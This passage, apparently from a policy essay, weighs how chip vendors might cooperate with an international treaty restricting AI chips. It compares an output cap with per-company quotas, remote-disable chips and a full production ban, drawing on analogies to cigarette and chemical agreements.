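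The draft restricts work on faster and more efficient chips, so it appears to allow a chip of the same speed with better security. If governments set a date after which monitored data centres could use only the new chips, vendors would have years of replacement sales. They would then lose money whenever somebody used a smuggled or hidden H100, because it would compete with the new chips.

Nvidia might dislike selling chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, which the draft would allow if the Council could not verify how their owners were using them. According to The Decoder, Nvidia has argued that a centrally controlled kill switch would be especially risky in healthcare, aviation and self-driving cars. It has also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan to build government access into encrypted communications, which failed because of security flaws. DuPont also opposed regulation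 for years, but it did not have to give a foreign government the power to switch off its products. Chips that only reported how customers used them would be easier for Nvidia to accept.

The cigarette agreements also give some support to adding a requirement that vendors pay for diverted chips. The remaining legal trade would encourage chip vendors to cooperate, as it did the chemical companies, only if approved buyers would take nearly every chip the vendors refused to sell to others.

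### The form of ban most likely to bring cooperation

No chip company has operated under such a treaty, so any ranking of its possible forms has to be inferred from the model and these other trades. On that basis, monitored trade with output capped below lawful demand looks better than a ban on all production. Under the cap, vendors could refuse suspect buyers at little cost and would still have the money and staff to trace missing chips. Requiring chips to be replaced with verifiable ones would give vendors more reason to support enforcement.

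The main weakness of an output cap is that vendors would still have a large legal market to protect by hiding leaks. The coalition could reduce this problem by dividing the cap into quotas for each company. A vendor would keep its quota if it promptly reported missing chips, but lose part of it to competitors if it concealed them. The coalition would also have to promise not to halt all production in response to an honest report. That promise might be hard to keep if the missing chips were enough to train a dangerous model.

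A production ban would need less day-to-day help from vendors, because inspectors would only have to confirm that factories had stopped. It would be the safer choice if governments doubted they could track new chips. But any chips left in warehouses would have no lawful buyer, so governments should be ready to buy them at close to the normal price on the day the ban begins.
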